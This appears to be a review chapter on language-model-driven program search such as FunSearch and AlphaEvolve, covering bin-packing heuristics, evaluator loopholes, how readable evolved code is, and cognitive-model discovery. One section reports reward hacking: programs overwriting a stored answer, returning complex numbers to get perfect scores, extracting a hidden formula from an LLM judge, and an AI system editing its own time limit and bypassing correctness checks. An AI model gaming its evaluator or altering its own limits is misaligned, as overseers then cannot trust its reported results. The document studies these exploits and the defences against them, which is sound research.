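The first three rows confirm the original result. In the last row, the rule used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. It ranked last of the ten rules on all 12 datasets, including one that also used a Weibull distribution but with different parameters. Best fit ranked first overall.

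FunSearch's rules for evenly distributed sizes did better. One came second overall, though it was never the sole winner on any dataset. Another was the best rule on one dataset and eighth overall. Sim and colleagues also constructed problems with sizes between 20 and 100, the range these two rules had evolved on, and ordered the items to favour competing rules. Where the two rules did not win, they came within 1% of the best result in 20% and 28% of cases, compared with 12% for best fit. So they can handle unusual orders as long as the sizes stay within that range.

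Romera-Paredes and colleagues claimed that their rules work for longer sequences, not that they work for every distribution, so these benchmarks limit the original result but don't contradict it. They do show that it is misleading to call such a rule better than best fit without naming the distribution, because best fit wasn't designed for any particular mix of item sizes.

### Why the rules fail elsewhere

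Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what the rules depend on. The clearest example is a rule for bins of 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units. If placing the item would leave at most 7 units free in one or more bins, the rule puts it in one of them. Otherwise it chooses a bin that will have more than 21 units left, opening a new one if necessary. It never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units, since nearly all such gaps would be too small for another item.

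The rule opens more bins at first and relies on later items to fill them. If only two items arrive, one of 100 and then one of 35, the rule uses two bins although both would fit in one. Herrmann and Pallez found that it does worse than best fit on average when there are fewer than about 90 items.

The evolved rule also packs small items poorly, using 40 bins for 1,000 items of size 5 where best fit uses 34. It stops filling each bin at 125 units because one more item would leave a gap of 20. All the problems in the search had 120 items and no small ones, so the evaluator could not penalize the rule for depending on either condition.

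Adjusting the numbers in the rules didn't solve this. Sim and colleagues tuned four of the evolved rules with standard software, using 5,000 evaluations on five problems for each rule. The rules' average excess across the benchmark improved by at most 0.9% and worsened by up to 2.5%. One rule got worse even on the kind of problem it had evolved for. On the largest problems of that kind, its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, above best fit's 4.94%. The tuning itself probably overfitted because it used so few problems.

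Herrmann and Pallez had more success with a simpler rule that has two adjustable numbers, the largest gap that counts as a tight fit and the smallest gap that counts as useful space. With suitable values, it slightly outperformed FunSearch's rules on the distributions those rules were made for and did best on the others they tried. Choosing the values for all their experiments took a few minutes on a laptop. The rule still needs many items and few small ones, and someone has to choose new values when the item sizes change, although with only two numbers it is clear what to change.

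### Gaps in the test cases

An evaluator can also miss whole categories of cases. The tiling problem from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad is to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. Georgiev and colleagues instructed AlphaEvolve to find a construction for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, such as 25 and 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square, but one of them gave inconsistent results when the researchers ran it on other values of n. The instruction had no effect on the score, so the search did not favor programs that followed it.

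A wider range of test cases would have exposed this during the search, but the language model shouldn't necessarily see more examples. Georgiev and colleagues got programs that worked more generally when the prompts showed the best solutions only for small n, while the evaluator also tested large n. They think fewer examples encourage more fundamental ideas.

### Flaws in the evaluator

Safety researchers usually call evaluator exploitation "reward hacking". It doesn't require any intention to cheat. A program that happens to trigger a flaw in the scoring may score higher than any real solution, and the loop will then select it and build on it.

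*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes several examples from Alexander Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers. In one case, the evolved function was supposed to calculate an answer, which the evaluator compared with a stored correct answer. FunSearch produced a function that found the stored answer in memory and changed it to something easier to match. Other programs altered their own inputs or returned values of a type the evaluator wasn't designed for, such as complex numbers instead of ordinary decimals.

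The type matters, for example, if an evaluator adds up squared errors and treats a total of 0 as perfect. With real numbers, the total is 0 only if every error is 0. With complex numbers, errors of 1 and i give 1² + i² = 1 − 1 = 0, so a wrong answer gets a perfect score.

Novikov doesn't say how the team noticed these cases. He suspects that searching for code is more prone to exploitation than searching for simpler objects, because the evaluator has to run the code. Even an invalid list of vectors can't change the memory of the computer that checks it.

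Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit the evaluator on the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its area. The evaluator estimated the overlaps and the area numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one for which these estimates gave too high a score. The researchers noticed because the scores were above 0.411, and mathematicians had already proved that the true value can't exceed that.

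Evaluators often check a condition only at selected points when it must hold everywhere, which creates more loopholes. For example, the function (x − 0.3)(x − 0.4) is zero or positive at every multiple of 0.1. An evaluator that checks only those points would accept it as never negative, but its value at 0.35 is −0.0025. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited such gaps.

Evolved programs also exploited a loophole in an evaluator that contained a language model. In this game, the programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They earned 1,000 units for each correct guess, paid 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, and paid 10 to ask a simple question. A cheap language model that knew the function answered the questions and was instructed never to reveal the function. But some ways of asking whether the function was periodic led the model to repeat the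 formula in its reply. The best programs were then the ones that extracted the formula fastest.

The researchers limited the replies to "yes" and "no" and treated anything else as "yes". This stopped the leak but not the model's mistakes, which were frequent for complicated functions. The resulting programs beat versions that couldn't ask questions but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

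Limits on computing time can also fail. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and two universities, uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. Its developers limited each run to two hours. According to Dharna and colleagues, when one experiment took too long, the system changed the limit in the code to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that made its script restart itself repeatedly until it crashed. The developers found these attempts easy to spot and fix.

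In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that another of its projects, the AI CUDA Engineer, had made programs for graphics chips run many times faster. The evaluator was supposed to measure speed and confirm that the results were correct. Outside users tested some of the programs and found that the claimed speedups weren't real. Sakana AI retracted the claims and explained that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

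Neural network training has the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues describe a network that learned to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The reward measured stability but not strain. The physicists recognized the danger when they saw the experiment and asked the team not to use the controller again. The team removed those coils from the network's options and retrained it.

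### Closing the loopholes

The most direct protection against tampering is to keep the correct answers, the time limits and the scoring code where the evolved program can't reach them. AgentDiscover runs its evaluator separately for this reason. In Smith's search for DNA patterns, the evolved programs could not access files, the network or the operating system.

The agents that wrote those programs could still search the web, and did so 3 to 14 times per run, mostly to look up standard algorithms and the known DNA patterns for the proteins in the benchmark. An agent could use these patterns to write a program that does well on those proteins but isn't good at finding new patterns. Isolating the program doesn't prevent this. Smith found similar web use in all versions of the loop, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

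Exact calculations remove the loopholes that come from rounding and sampling. Georgiev and colleagues used them for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so they wrote a stricter check that counted only the small cells certain to stay inside the corridor. This check showed that their object has a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate is 1.84. Both figures are higher than the 1.77 they estimated for the better of two earlier designs. The strict check lowered the volume figure only slightly in this case, but it took careful programming.

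A strict check can be a poor guide for the search because it may reject every early attempt without indicating which is closest. Georgiev and colleagues therefore sometimes used a more gradual score during the search and applied a stricter standard to the result. For the kissing number problem, the score was the total overlap between spheres. Once it fell below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could show that an exact arrangement existed nearby. A loophole in the gradual score can still waste computing time, but results that exploit it won't pass the final check.

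Calculating the score by a second method can reveal errors in the first. In a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues calculated the total area with a geometry library and checked it by sampling points. A program that exploits a bug in the library is unlikely to get the same false score from sampling. The second method has to work differently, since rerunning the same flawed evaluator would only repeat the wrong score. Having other people check the result also helps, as the CUDA case shows.

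Randomised tests prevent programs from memorising the answers. The guessing game used about a hundred hidden functions and changed their coefficients between runs, so storing a particular formula was useless. Programs could still extract formulas from the language model, because that method worked for any function.

Staged tests mainly save money by filtering out broken programs early. A later stage catches an exploit only if it checks something the earlier stage missed.

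Formal specifications can rule out numerical tricks, but people still have to check the specifications, because the agents in the quantum study found loopholes in them too. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which uses AlphaEvolve, gives mathematicians the job of designing evaluators "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

Reading the winning program is a useful last check because many exploits are obvious in the code, such as a packing rule that accesses the evaluator's memory or an experiment that changes its own time limit. Overfitting is harder to see. FunSearch's Weibull rule has only a few lines, but it subtracts the score of each bin from the score of the next one. Herrmann and Pallez could not tell from the code how it would behave, and had to compare its decisions with those of a simpler rule, item by item.

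An impossibly high score is a useful warning that a program is exploiting the evaluator, but it only reveals large exploits. If a flaw in the evaluator adds 1% to the score, the result looks like ordinary progress, so small gains need an independent check as much as large ones do.

### Do stronger models exploit evaluators more?

Even a weak model can exploit an evaluator. Novikov describes the models behind FunSearch as "very simple", yet they produced a program that tampered with the stored answer. FunSearch made up for their weakness by sampling many programs. If a model writes a working exploit once in 100,000 attempts, a million attempts will produce about ten, and the search can select an exploit even if only one appears.

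AlphaEvolve and its successors take far fewer samples. At the same rate, a search with 1,000 samples would have only a 1% chance of producing an exploit. But a stronger model knows more about programming, so it may write exploits more often. If the rate rose to one in 1,000, the chance would be 63%.

Stronger models may find exploits in fewer attempts, though the evidence is indirect. In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a more expensive one to reach good results on an autocorrelation problem, and that the gap tended to grow on harder problems. The same pattern should hold for exploits if they are like other programs with high scores, but this is a conjecture because the study counted calls needed for legitimate solutions.

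Dharna and colleagues argue that modern AI models can "supercharge" older forms of reward hacking. Their evidence is a set of accounts chosen because they were surprising, so it can't show how often exploitation happens or whether it is increasing. The quantum study from November 2026 doesn't compare its Gemini 4 agents with weaker models. A direct test of the claim would give several models the same number of attempts against the same flawed evaluator and count the exploits.

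Smith found that the steps the agent was instructed to take also affected which exploits appeared, even though most of those steps didn't improve the score. A comparison of models would therefore have to use the same prompts and search procedure.

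## What people can learn from reading evolved programs

People who call a program readable may mean that they can run it by hand, predict its decisions without running it, change it without side effects, or explain why it works. A short program can be easy to run by hand but still very hard to explain.

### Tests of readability

FunSearch's packing rule for the Weibull distribution is a good test case because its calculation takes only three lines. For an item of size s and a bin with b of its 100 units left, the first line calculates

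(b − 100)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.

The second line makes this number negative unless the item fills the bin exactly. The third line subtracts the number for the previous bin in the list from each bin's number. The item goes into the bin with the highest result.

Anyone with a calculator can run this rule. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two used bins have 60 and 80 units left, and the empty bins come after them in the list.

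| Order of the used bins | First bin | Second bin | First empty bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80 | −42.3 | 28.2 | 7.7 | The bin with 80 units left |
| 80, 60 | −14.1 | −28.2 | 35.9 | An empty bin |

The decision depends on the order of the bins, which has nothing to do with how well the item fits. A programmer who sorted the bins to make the code faster would accidentally change the packing. Best fit doesn't have this problem because it scores each bin separately.

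Herrmann and Pallez count a method as interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. They concluded that a reader of the code could not have predicted that this rule packs better than best fit. They could tell from the first two lines that the rule favours an exact fit, but they could not work out the third. After several rounds of experiments, they arrived at an approximate description, in which the rule uses an exact fit if there is one, otherwise the emptiest used bin if more than about 20 units would remain, and otherwise a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code, and the description wrongly predicts the bin with 80 units left for the second row of the table. Herrmann and Pallez say that a complete black box would have required the same kind of analysis.

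A different FunSearch program allows a full explanation. It concerns messages written with nine symbols, numbered 0 to 8 and arranged in a circle. A receiver can mistake each symbol for either of its neighbours. The aim is to find as many messages as possible such that any two are at least two steps apart in at least one position. For messages of three symbols (a, b, c), the evolved priority is

(b + 2c − 4a) mod 9 + (a + 2b + 4c) mod 9,

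where "mod 9" means the remainder after division by 9.

Algebra shows why this works. Doubling the first bracket gives the second bracket minus 9a, so the first remainder, r, determines the second. The priority is highest when r = 8, and 81 messages have that remainder, because a and c can take any value and then only one b fits. A receiver can confuse two messages only if each symbol differs by at most one step. Such a difference changes b + 2c − 4a by some combination of 1, 2 and 4, which is never 0 and at most 7 in size, so the two messages can't have the same remainder. The receiver therefore can't confuse any two of the 81 messages, and 81 is the best known result. The algebra also shows that a programmer can safely remove the second bracket for three symbols.

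Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that the same few lines also match the best known results for messages of four to seven symbols. This argument doesn't cover those lengths, which they left for mathematicians to analyze.

### A symmetry in the code for admissible sets

The best-known case of researchers learning from an evolved program involves the admissible sets that FunSearch used to improve the bound on cap sets. All vectors in such a set have the same number of nonzero entries, but no two have them in the same combination of positions. For any three vectors, there must be at least one position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and a nonzero number.

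FunSearch first looked for vectors of length 12 with seven nonzero entries. There are 792 ways to choose seven positions out of 12, so a full set has 792 vectors. The search found a priority function that builds a full set, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the code to understand how. The function goes through the positions of a vector v and subtracts points. Two of its four conditions are, in simplified form:

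```
for i = 0, 1, ..., 11:
    if v[i] is 1:
        subtract 0.9 ^ (i mod 4)
    if v[i] and v[i-4] are both 1:
        subtract 0.98 ^ (30 - (i mod 4))
```

Positions 0, 4 and 8 all have remainder 0 when divided by 4, so the function treats them alike. It also compares each position with the one four places earlier, and in Python, counting back four places from position 0 leads to position 8. These three positions therefore form a closed group, and the other nine form three more.

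Suppose positions 0, 4 and 8 contain 1, 1 and 0. The first condition subtracts 1 twice and the second subtracts 0.55 once, for a total of 2.55. The total stays the same if the values rotate to 0, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 1. Each group can rotate independently without changing the priority, a symmetry that nobody specified.

Equal priorities don't guarantee that the finished set is symmetric, because the skeleton skips any vector that would break the rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues checked the set directly and found that it was symmetric. Three of the five runs found a full set, and all three found a symmetric one, even though fewer than 1% of full sets of this size have the symmetry.

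The researchers then restricted the skeleton to symmetric sets. Three positions can hold 27 combinations of values, which form 11 groups if rotations count as the same. Four groups break the rule on their own, which leaves seven. For vectors of length 24, this reduces the possibilities from about 280 billion to 5.8 million, before the search fixes the number of nonzero entries. The restricted search found a full set of 3,003 vectors of length 15, then partial sets of 43,596 vectors of length 21 and 237,984 of length 24. The length-24 set gave the best bound on the growth of cap sets.

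The code also helped Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the cap set of 512 vectors. They noticed that the first 128 vectors in the program's output contained no zeros, but there are 256 vectors without zeros, so they needed to know which half the program had chosen. The code compares three pairs of mirrored positions: the second and eighth, the third and seventh, and the fourth and sixth. The chosen vectors are those with equal values in at least two of the pairs. The researchers found the conditions for the other 384 vectors by studying the vectors themselves. The resulting description of the set is complete and resembles the long-known construction of 112 vectors in dimension 6, but it doesn't explain why such a large cap set exists.

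### Search programs

The admissible sets and the cap set both came from constructor programs, while AlphaEvolve's program for multiplying matrices is a search program. Optimisation programs like this can run to hundreds of lines, and many add random noise that they gradually reduce on a schedule.

A reader can learn about optimisation from such code, for example that penalising weights far from whole or half numbers helps the program find exact schemes. But changing the noise affects how often the search succeeds, not how many multiplications it takes to multiply two matrices. The scheme with 48 multiplications is correct, but neither it nor the program that found it reveals a general principle, unlike the one line of algebra that shows why three multiplications are enough to multiply two complex numbers.

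### Comments, names and dead code

Misleading names, such as "residual" in the Borg rule, and misleading comments can give readers the wrong idea about a program. Herrmann and Pallez print a packing rule from Evolution of Heuristics in which a comment describes one line as a penalty for large bins. The line adds 0.8 to a bin's score if the space left over would be more than three times the item's size, and 0.3 otherwise. The rule chooses the bin with the highest score, so this line favours large bins. It is unclear whether a person or a language model wrote the comment.

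Dead code, which has no effect on the result, can also confuse readers. In the function behind the set of 43,596 vectors, the last line of the scoring adds about 50 million times the square of a variable called "coeff". That variable is always 0, although the large multiplier makes this look like the most important term. The line remained even after Romera-Paredes and colleagues edited their published functions by removing unused lines, renaming variables and adding comments. Some of the published code's readability therefore comes from their editing.

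Deleting code that looks useless can be risky. FunSearch's rule for bins of 150 units has 11 branches, six of which give slightly different scores to gaps of 8 to 21 units. The differences never matter, because an empty bin always scores higher, and Herrmann and Pallez point out that five of the six branches are unnecessary. But deleting all six would change the rule, because these gaps would then get the same score as an empty bin.

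Software can find some dead code by removing a line and testing whether any output changes, though the line may still matter in cases the tests don't cover. To check whether a comment is accurate, a person or another model has to understand the code.

### Length and simplicity scores

Program length is a convenient but sometimes misleading measure of simplicity. The Weibull rule is much shorter than the rule with 11 branches, yet Herrmann and Pallez found the longer one easier to understand. FunSearch measures length in characters, so replacing a clear variable name with a single letter counts as an improvement. The bias toward shorter programs is mild, since among programs with the same scores, the shortest is at most 2.7 times as likely to enter a prompt as the longest.

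For the admissible sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues wanted a function that described the set closely, without relying on the skeleton to reject unsuitable vectors. So they ran the search again with a different measure, a penalty of one millionth of a point for each rejected vector that ranked above some vector in the set. Only 531,441 vectors of length 12 exist, so the total penalty was always less than the value of one extra vector in the set. The new function had nine conditions instead of four, but it made the four groups of positions easier to see.

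AlphaEvolve's users can have a language model grade programs for simplicity. This grader can consider clear names and familiar structure, which a character count ignores. But it may also reward helpful-looking comments that misdescribe the code, and the search would then produce more of them. Removing comments and replacing variable names before grading would reduce this risk. A stricter evaluator could have the model predict the program's output on new inputs and compare the predictions with the real output. But a program whose output a language model can predict may still be hard for a person to understand.

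### Davis's criticism of FunSearch

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) argues that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, acknowledges that he isn't an expert on AI for mathematics. He mainly objects that the language model plays a shallow role. It receives two functions and writes a third, millions of times, without being told what the problem is. He argues that even a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no opportunity to use that ability.

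The example prompt in the FunSearch paper does name the problem, cap sets, in its first line, and another line explains that the function decides which vectors to add. But the prompt leaves out the skeleton and the evaluator, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model makes little use of the context. Davis's description is therefore largely accurate for FunSearch. It fits AlphaEvolve less well, because AlphaEvolve's results improved when its prompts included background material.

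Davis also provides evidence that the language model helps the search. In the best run on the set of 3,003 vectors, the starting function was 1,161 vectors short, and after 840 calls to the model the search was 468 short. Random edits needed more than a million programs to come within 800. This shows that training on human code is useful for writing priority functions, but it doesn't show that the model understands the mathematics.

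A second dispute is over why FunSearch works on large problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that it does so partly because it favours short programs, and structured objects have short descriptions. Davis replies that a program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility, but it would take impossibly long to run. Romera-Paredes and colleagues could answer that FunSearch's time limit excludes such programs, so the search favours code that is both short and fast. That makes their explanation more plausible, but Davis is right that they offer little evidence for it.

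Davis considers the discovery of the symmetry the most interesting part of the project. He accepts that it could not have happened without readable code, but he gives 99.99% of the credit to Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who co-wrote the paper. The paper names three people who worked on the admissible sets, so Ellenberg may not deserve all of that credit. But Davis's broader point about the human contribution holds, because FunSearch produced a symmetric function and people had to recognise the symmetry and decide to use it.

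He thought it impossible to predict whether there would be more such cases, and pointed out that several earlier successes of AI in mathematics were not followed by others. He also noted that the paper doesn't report whether the team had tried FunSearch on other problems without success. The later AlphaEvolve studies do report problems on which the system fell short of the best known result.

### What mathematicians have learned

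Ellenberg continued this work with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, which presents a version of FunSearch for mathematicians without machine-learning expertise or powerful computers. They tested it on three problems and report that it sometimes learns principles that apply beyond the problem used in the search. This is evidence that the programs can generalise, but a program can generalise without anyone understanding it.

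Mathematicians can learn from a good example even if the program that found it is hard to follow. In a statement that Novikov and colleagues published in May 2026, Terence Tao says that tools such as AlphaEvolve let mathematicians quickly look for counterexamples to a proposed inequality, or check their beliefs about which object is the best possible. He says this improves their intuition and makes proofs easier to find. Tao's own papers that grew out of AlphaEvolve's constructions fit this description.

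FunSearch's packing rules have had less influence on how people design algorithms. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper, and 91 of them mentioned bin packing. Herrmann and Pallez examined those 91 and a sample of the rest, and found none that built on the ideas in the evolved rules. Researchers who wanted better rules ran new searches instead. The exception is Herrmann and Pallez's own rule with two adjustable numbers, and they concede that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them.

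Herrmann and Pallez knew of no earlier study of why evolved packing rules work. In their own study, two experts struggled with a few programs, but neither they nor FunSearch's developers tested how well other readers understand evolved code. To test this, one group of programmers could read a rule and predict its decisions on new inputs, while another group makes the same predictions after seeing only examples of its decisions. If both groups did equally well, reading the code would not have improved the predictions.

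## Direct search compared with distilling a trained network

A study in cosmology shows each step of distilling a formula from a trained network. Distillation and direct search are easier to compare in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers have tried both networks and evolved programs on the same records of people's and animals' choices.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, distilled a formula from a network that predicts how dense dark matter is. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe and gathers in clumps called halos. The overdensity of a halo is

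δ = (ρ − ρ̄)/ρ̄,

where ρ is the density around it and ρ̄ is the average density. A halo in a region three times as dense as average has δ = 2. The task was to predict δ from the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours, using a simulation with 215,854 halos.

They used a graph network, a type of network for objects that influence one another. It has the form

δᵢ = f(hᵢ, Σⱼ g(hᵢ, hⱼ)),

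where hᵢ stands for the properties of halo i, and f and g are both neural networks. The network g takes a pair of halos and returns a list of 100 numbers, called a message. The software adds up all the messages for halo i, and f turns the total into a prediction.

The distillation had four steps:

1. Cranmer and colleagues trained f and g together, with a penalty on the size of the messages. The penalty pushes any number the network can do without towards zero, and in the end only one of the 100 carried information.
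2. They recorded that number for random pairs of halos, and the output of f for random halos.
3. Eureqa fitted formulas of increasing complexity to each part. They kept the one where the error fell most sharply for the added complexity.
4. They put the two formulas in place of the two networks and fitted the constants again, this time to the original data.

The result was

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇),

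where M is a halo's mass and dᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand and 0.421 for a constant. The hand-made formula adds up the masses of all halos within a fixed distance, so a halo just inside the limit counts fully and one just outside counts for nothing. In the new formula, a neighbour's influence fades with distance. The new formula also has seven constants instead of three, so part of the gain may come from its greater flexibility.

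Cranmer and colleagues argue that the search would be hopeless without the network. If f and g each have a billion candidate formulas, there are 10¹⁸ combinations. A trained network provides separate data for each part, which leaves only two billion formulas to try. These counts apply only to a search that tries every formula, which neither genetic programming nor a language model does. People chose the structure with f and g, so a direct search could use it as a skeleton too. But it would still have to judge both parts by their combined prediction, because the simulation provides values for δ but not for g.

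They also tested the method on simulated particles with known forces. For particles joined by springs, the message was roughly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), a mixture of the two components of the true force, where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances and r is the total distance. Without the penalty, the messages had almost no relation to the force. With electric charges, however, even the penalised messages were nearly unrelated to it, with an R² of 0.004 in two dimensions, while a network limited to two numbers per message reached 0.947. A scientist studying an unknown law couldn't check the messages this way, because the check requires knowing the true force.

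### Where the formula and the network disagree

In a further test, Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest fifth of the halos, those with δ above 1, and repeated the whole procedure. They obtained a formula of the same form. The table shows the average errors.

| | Halos used in training | Halos with δ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on familiar halos but 37% lower on the dense ones. The formula is therefore a better model of dense halos than the network it came from, but it is a poor guide to the network's predictions for them, which must differ from the formula's by at least 0.05 on average. This is a single test within one simulated universe, so it doesn't show that formulas always generalise better.

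A distilled rule can drift further from its network when each decision affects the next. Suppose an engineer distils a bin-packing rule that agrees with the network on 99% of decisions. If the errors are independent, the rule has only a 30% chance of agreeing on all 120 items in a sequence. After the first disagreement, the bins contain different items, and the rule may face situations missing from the recorded decisions. The engineer can run the rule, record what the network would do in those situations, and fit the rule again. A directly evolved rule doesn't have this problem, because the evaluator scores the consequences of the rule's own decisions.

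### Programs that predict choices

In a bandit task, a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards change over time. The traditional model gives each option a value Q and updates it after each choice:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the reward and α is the learning rate. If Q is 50, the reward is 100 and α is 0.2, the new value is 60. The model then gives options with higher values a higher probability of being the next choice. Recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one trial to the next, usually predict choices better but are black boxes.

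*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) introduced CogFunSearch, which adapts FunSearch to evolve programs that predict choices. For each of three species, the evolved programs predicted behaviour better than the best hand-made models. But *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports that early searches of this kind did not match neural networks.

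Their own system, DataDIVER, uses AlphaEvolve instead of FunSearch. Each program receives the last choice, the last reward and its stored memory, and returns a probability for each option. The score is the normalised likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the program gave to the choices the subject made. If these probabilities were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the score would be the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71.

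Kasenberg and colleagues evolved the programs on half of the subjects and tested them on the other half. For each subject, they fitted parameters such as learning rates on some of the sessions and scored the program on the rest. Each fly had only one session, so the flies shared parameters. The table shows the differences in normalised likelihood on the held-out subjects, in percentage points.

| Task | Program compared with hand-made model | Program compared with network |
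|---|---|---|
| Humans choosing between four keys | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats choosing between two ports | +0.50 | No significant difference |
| Flies choosing between two odours | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys choosing between three images | +0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats in a two-step task | +1.4 | +0.17 |

In the two-step task, a choice only makes one of two outcomes more likely, and the outcome determines the chance of a reward.

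Averaged over the five datasets, the programs and networks performed about equally well. The programs' large win on monkeys is weak evidence for their quality, because the network there did worse than even the hand-made model, probably for lack of data. On humans, the programs closed most of the gap between the hand-made model and the network but still did worse than the network. The networks were also fairly basic, with a single recurrent layer of at most 128 units, so a more advanced one might have done better.

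### The price of matching a network

The programs that matched the networks were not easy to read. Kasenberg and colleagues measured complexity by Halstead effort, which estimates how much work a programmer needs to understand a piece of code. With N symbols in total, η₁ different operators, η₂ different variables or constants, and N₂ uses of those variables or constants, it is

E = N log₂(η₁ + η₂) · (η₁/2) · (N₂/η₂).

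If a pair of brackets counts as one operator, the update q = q + a*(r − q) has an effort of 125. The update q = r, which only stores the latest reward, has an effort of 2.4.

On average, the most accurate programs had 12.7 times the effort of the hand-made models, and one of them kept 20 variables in memory. A second search then simplified the programs while requiring them to keep a fixed share of the improvement over the hand-made model.

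| Share of the improvement to keep | Effort compared with the most accurate program | The researchers' view of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | Readily understandable |
| 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| 90% | 30% | Often not fully understandable |

None of these programs was both easy to read and as accurate as the best program. The simplest ones are still an advance, since they had on average about 59% of the effort of the hand-made models. Of all 58 evolved programs, 54 predicted significantly better than those models. The researchers judged readability themselves and did not test it with other readers.

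Simplifying the programs also led to new ideas about behaviour. In the human task, the value of a chosen key appeared to change gradually, as in the traditional model. When software removed operations one at a time, it showed that the program could replace the old value with the latest reward. The values of the other keys drift towards the recent average reward. If a key gave 80 points two trials ago and 30 just now, its value is 30, but the earlier 80 has raised the values of the other keys and made switching more likely. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the existing data, although the traditional model predicts the opposite.

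Earlier models treated the appeal of a new image as part of its expected reward. Eight of the nine simplified monkey programs instead tracked novelty separately, so that it could fade at its own rate. This better explained the monkeys' initial preference for new images.

### GeCCo, SPICE and DisCo

GeCCo also searches directly. A language model writes cognitive models as Python functions and revises them after seeing how well they predict. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that GeCCo's models matched or exceeded both the best hand-made models and Centaur. Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, is a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments.

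SPICE (*Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations*) takes the distillation route. It fits recurrent networks to behaviour, then looks for equations with few terms. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) contrast SPICE with GeCCo in *Toward an automated science of the mind*. They write that GeCCo can produce almost any kind of model but inherits biases from the language model's training data, while SPICE relies more on the behavioural data but can express fewer kinds of model. The paper suggests combining the two but gives no scores for them on the same task. DataDIVER's results don't show which approach works better either, because they compare programs with networks, not with equations distilled from those networks.

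Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, tried direct search on three other human tasks. Their system, DisCo, evolved 200 candidate models per run with a language model of 32 billion parameters. Its score was the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood of the data. Lower is better, so an extra parameter must improve the fit enough to pay for itself. The table shows average scores on held-out participants.

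| Task | Hand-made model | DisCo, starting without an expert's model | DisCo, starting from the hand-made model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

All of these searches improved on the experts' models. On the learning task, the best average gain is equivalent to giving each actual choice about 6% more probability, assuming the models had the same number of parameters. Starting from the expert's model improved results on the planning task but worsened them on the other two, perhaps because the search stayed too close to that model.

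DisCo also checks for programs that exploit the evaluator. A program that receives the whole record of an experiment could "predict" a choice by reading it, or by using rewards that came later. The check changes later entries at random and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change. Kwon and colleagues found that without the check, models tended to use information that should have been unavailable to them, and their parameters were less consistently related to separate measures of people's thinking.

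### The argument for direct search

The argument for direct search is that the readable program is itself the model, nobody has to deploy a black box, and the score applies to the program that people will read.

An evolved program makes the predictions itself, so there is no separate mechanism for its code to misdescribe. With distillation, the formula can misdescribe the network for as long as the network stays in use. Someone who used the dark-matter formula to predict the network's output for a dense halo would often be wrong. But Cranmer and colleagues replaced the network with the formula, which made the formula the model, just as an evolved program is. The premise therefore counts against keeping the network and explaining it with a formula, but only weakly against distillation that discards the network.

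With either method, the resulting model can differ from the thing it describes. Kasenberg and colleagues warn that their programs may not match the mechanisms in the brain, however well they predict behaviour, and recommend treating the programs as hypotheses.

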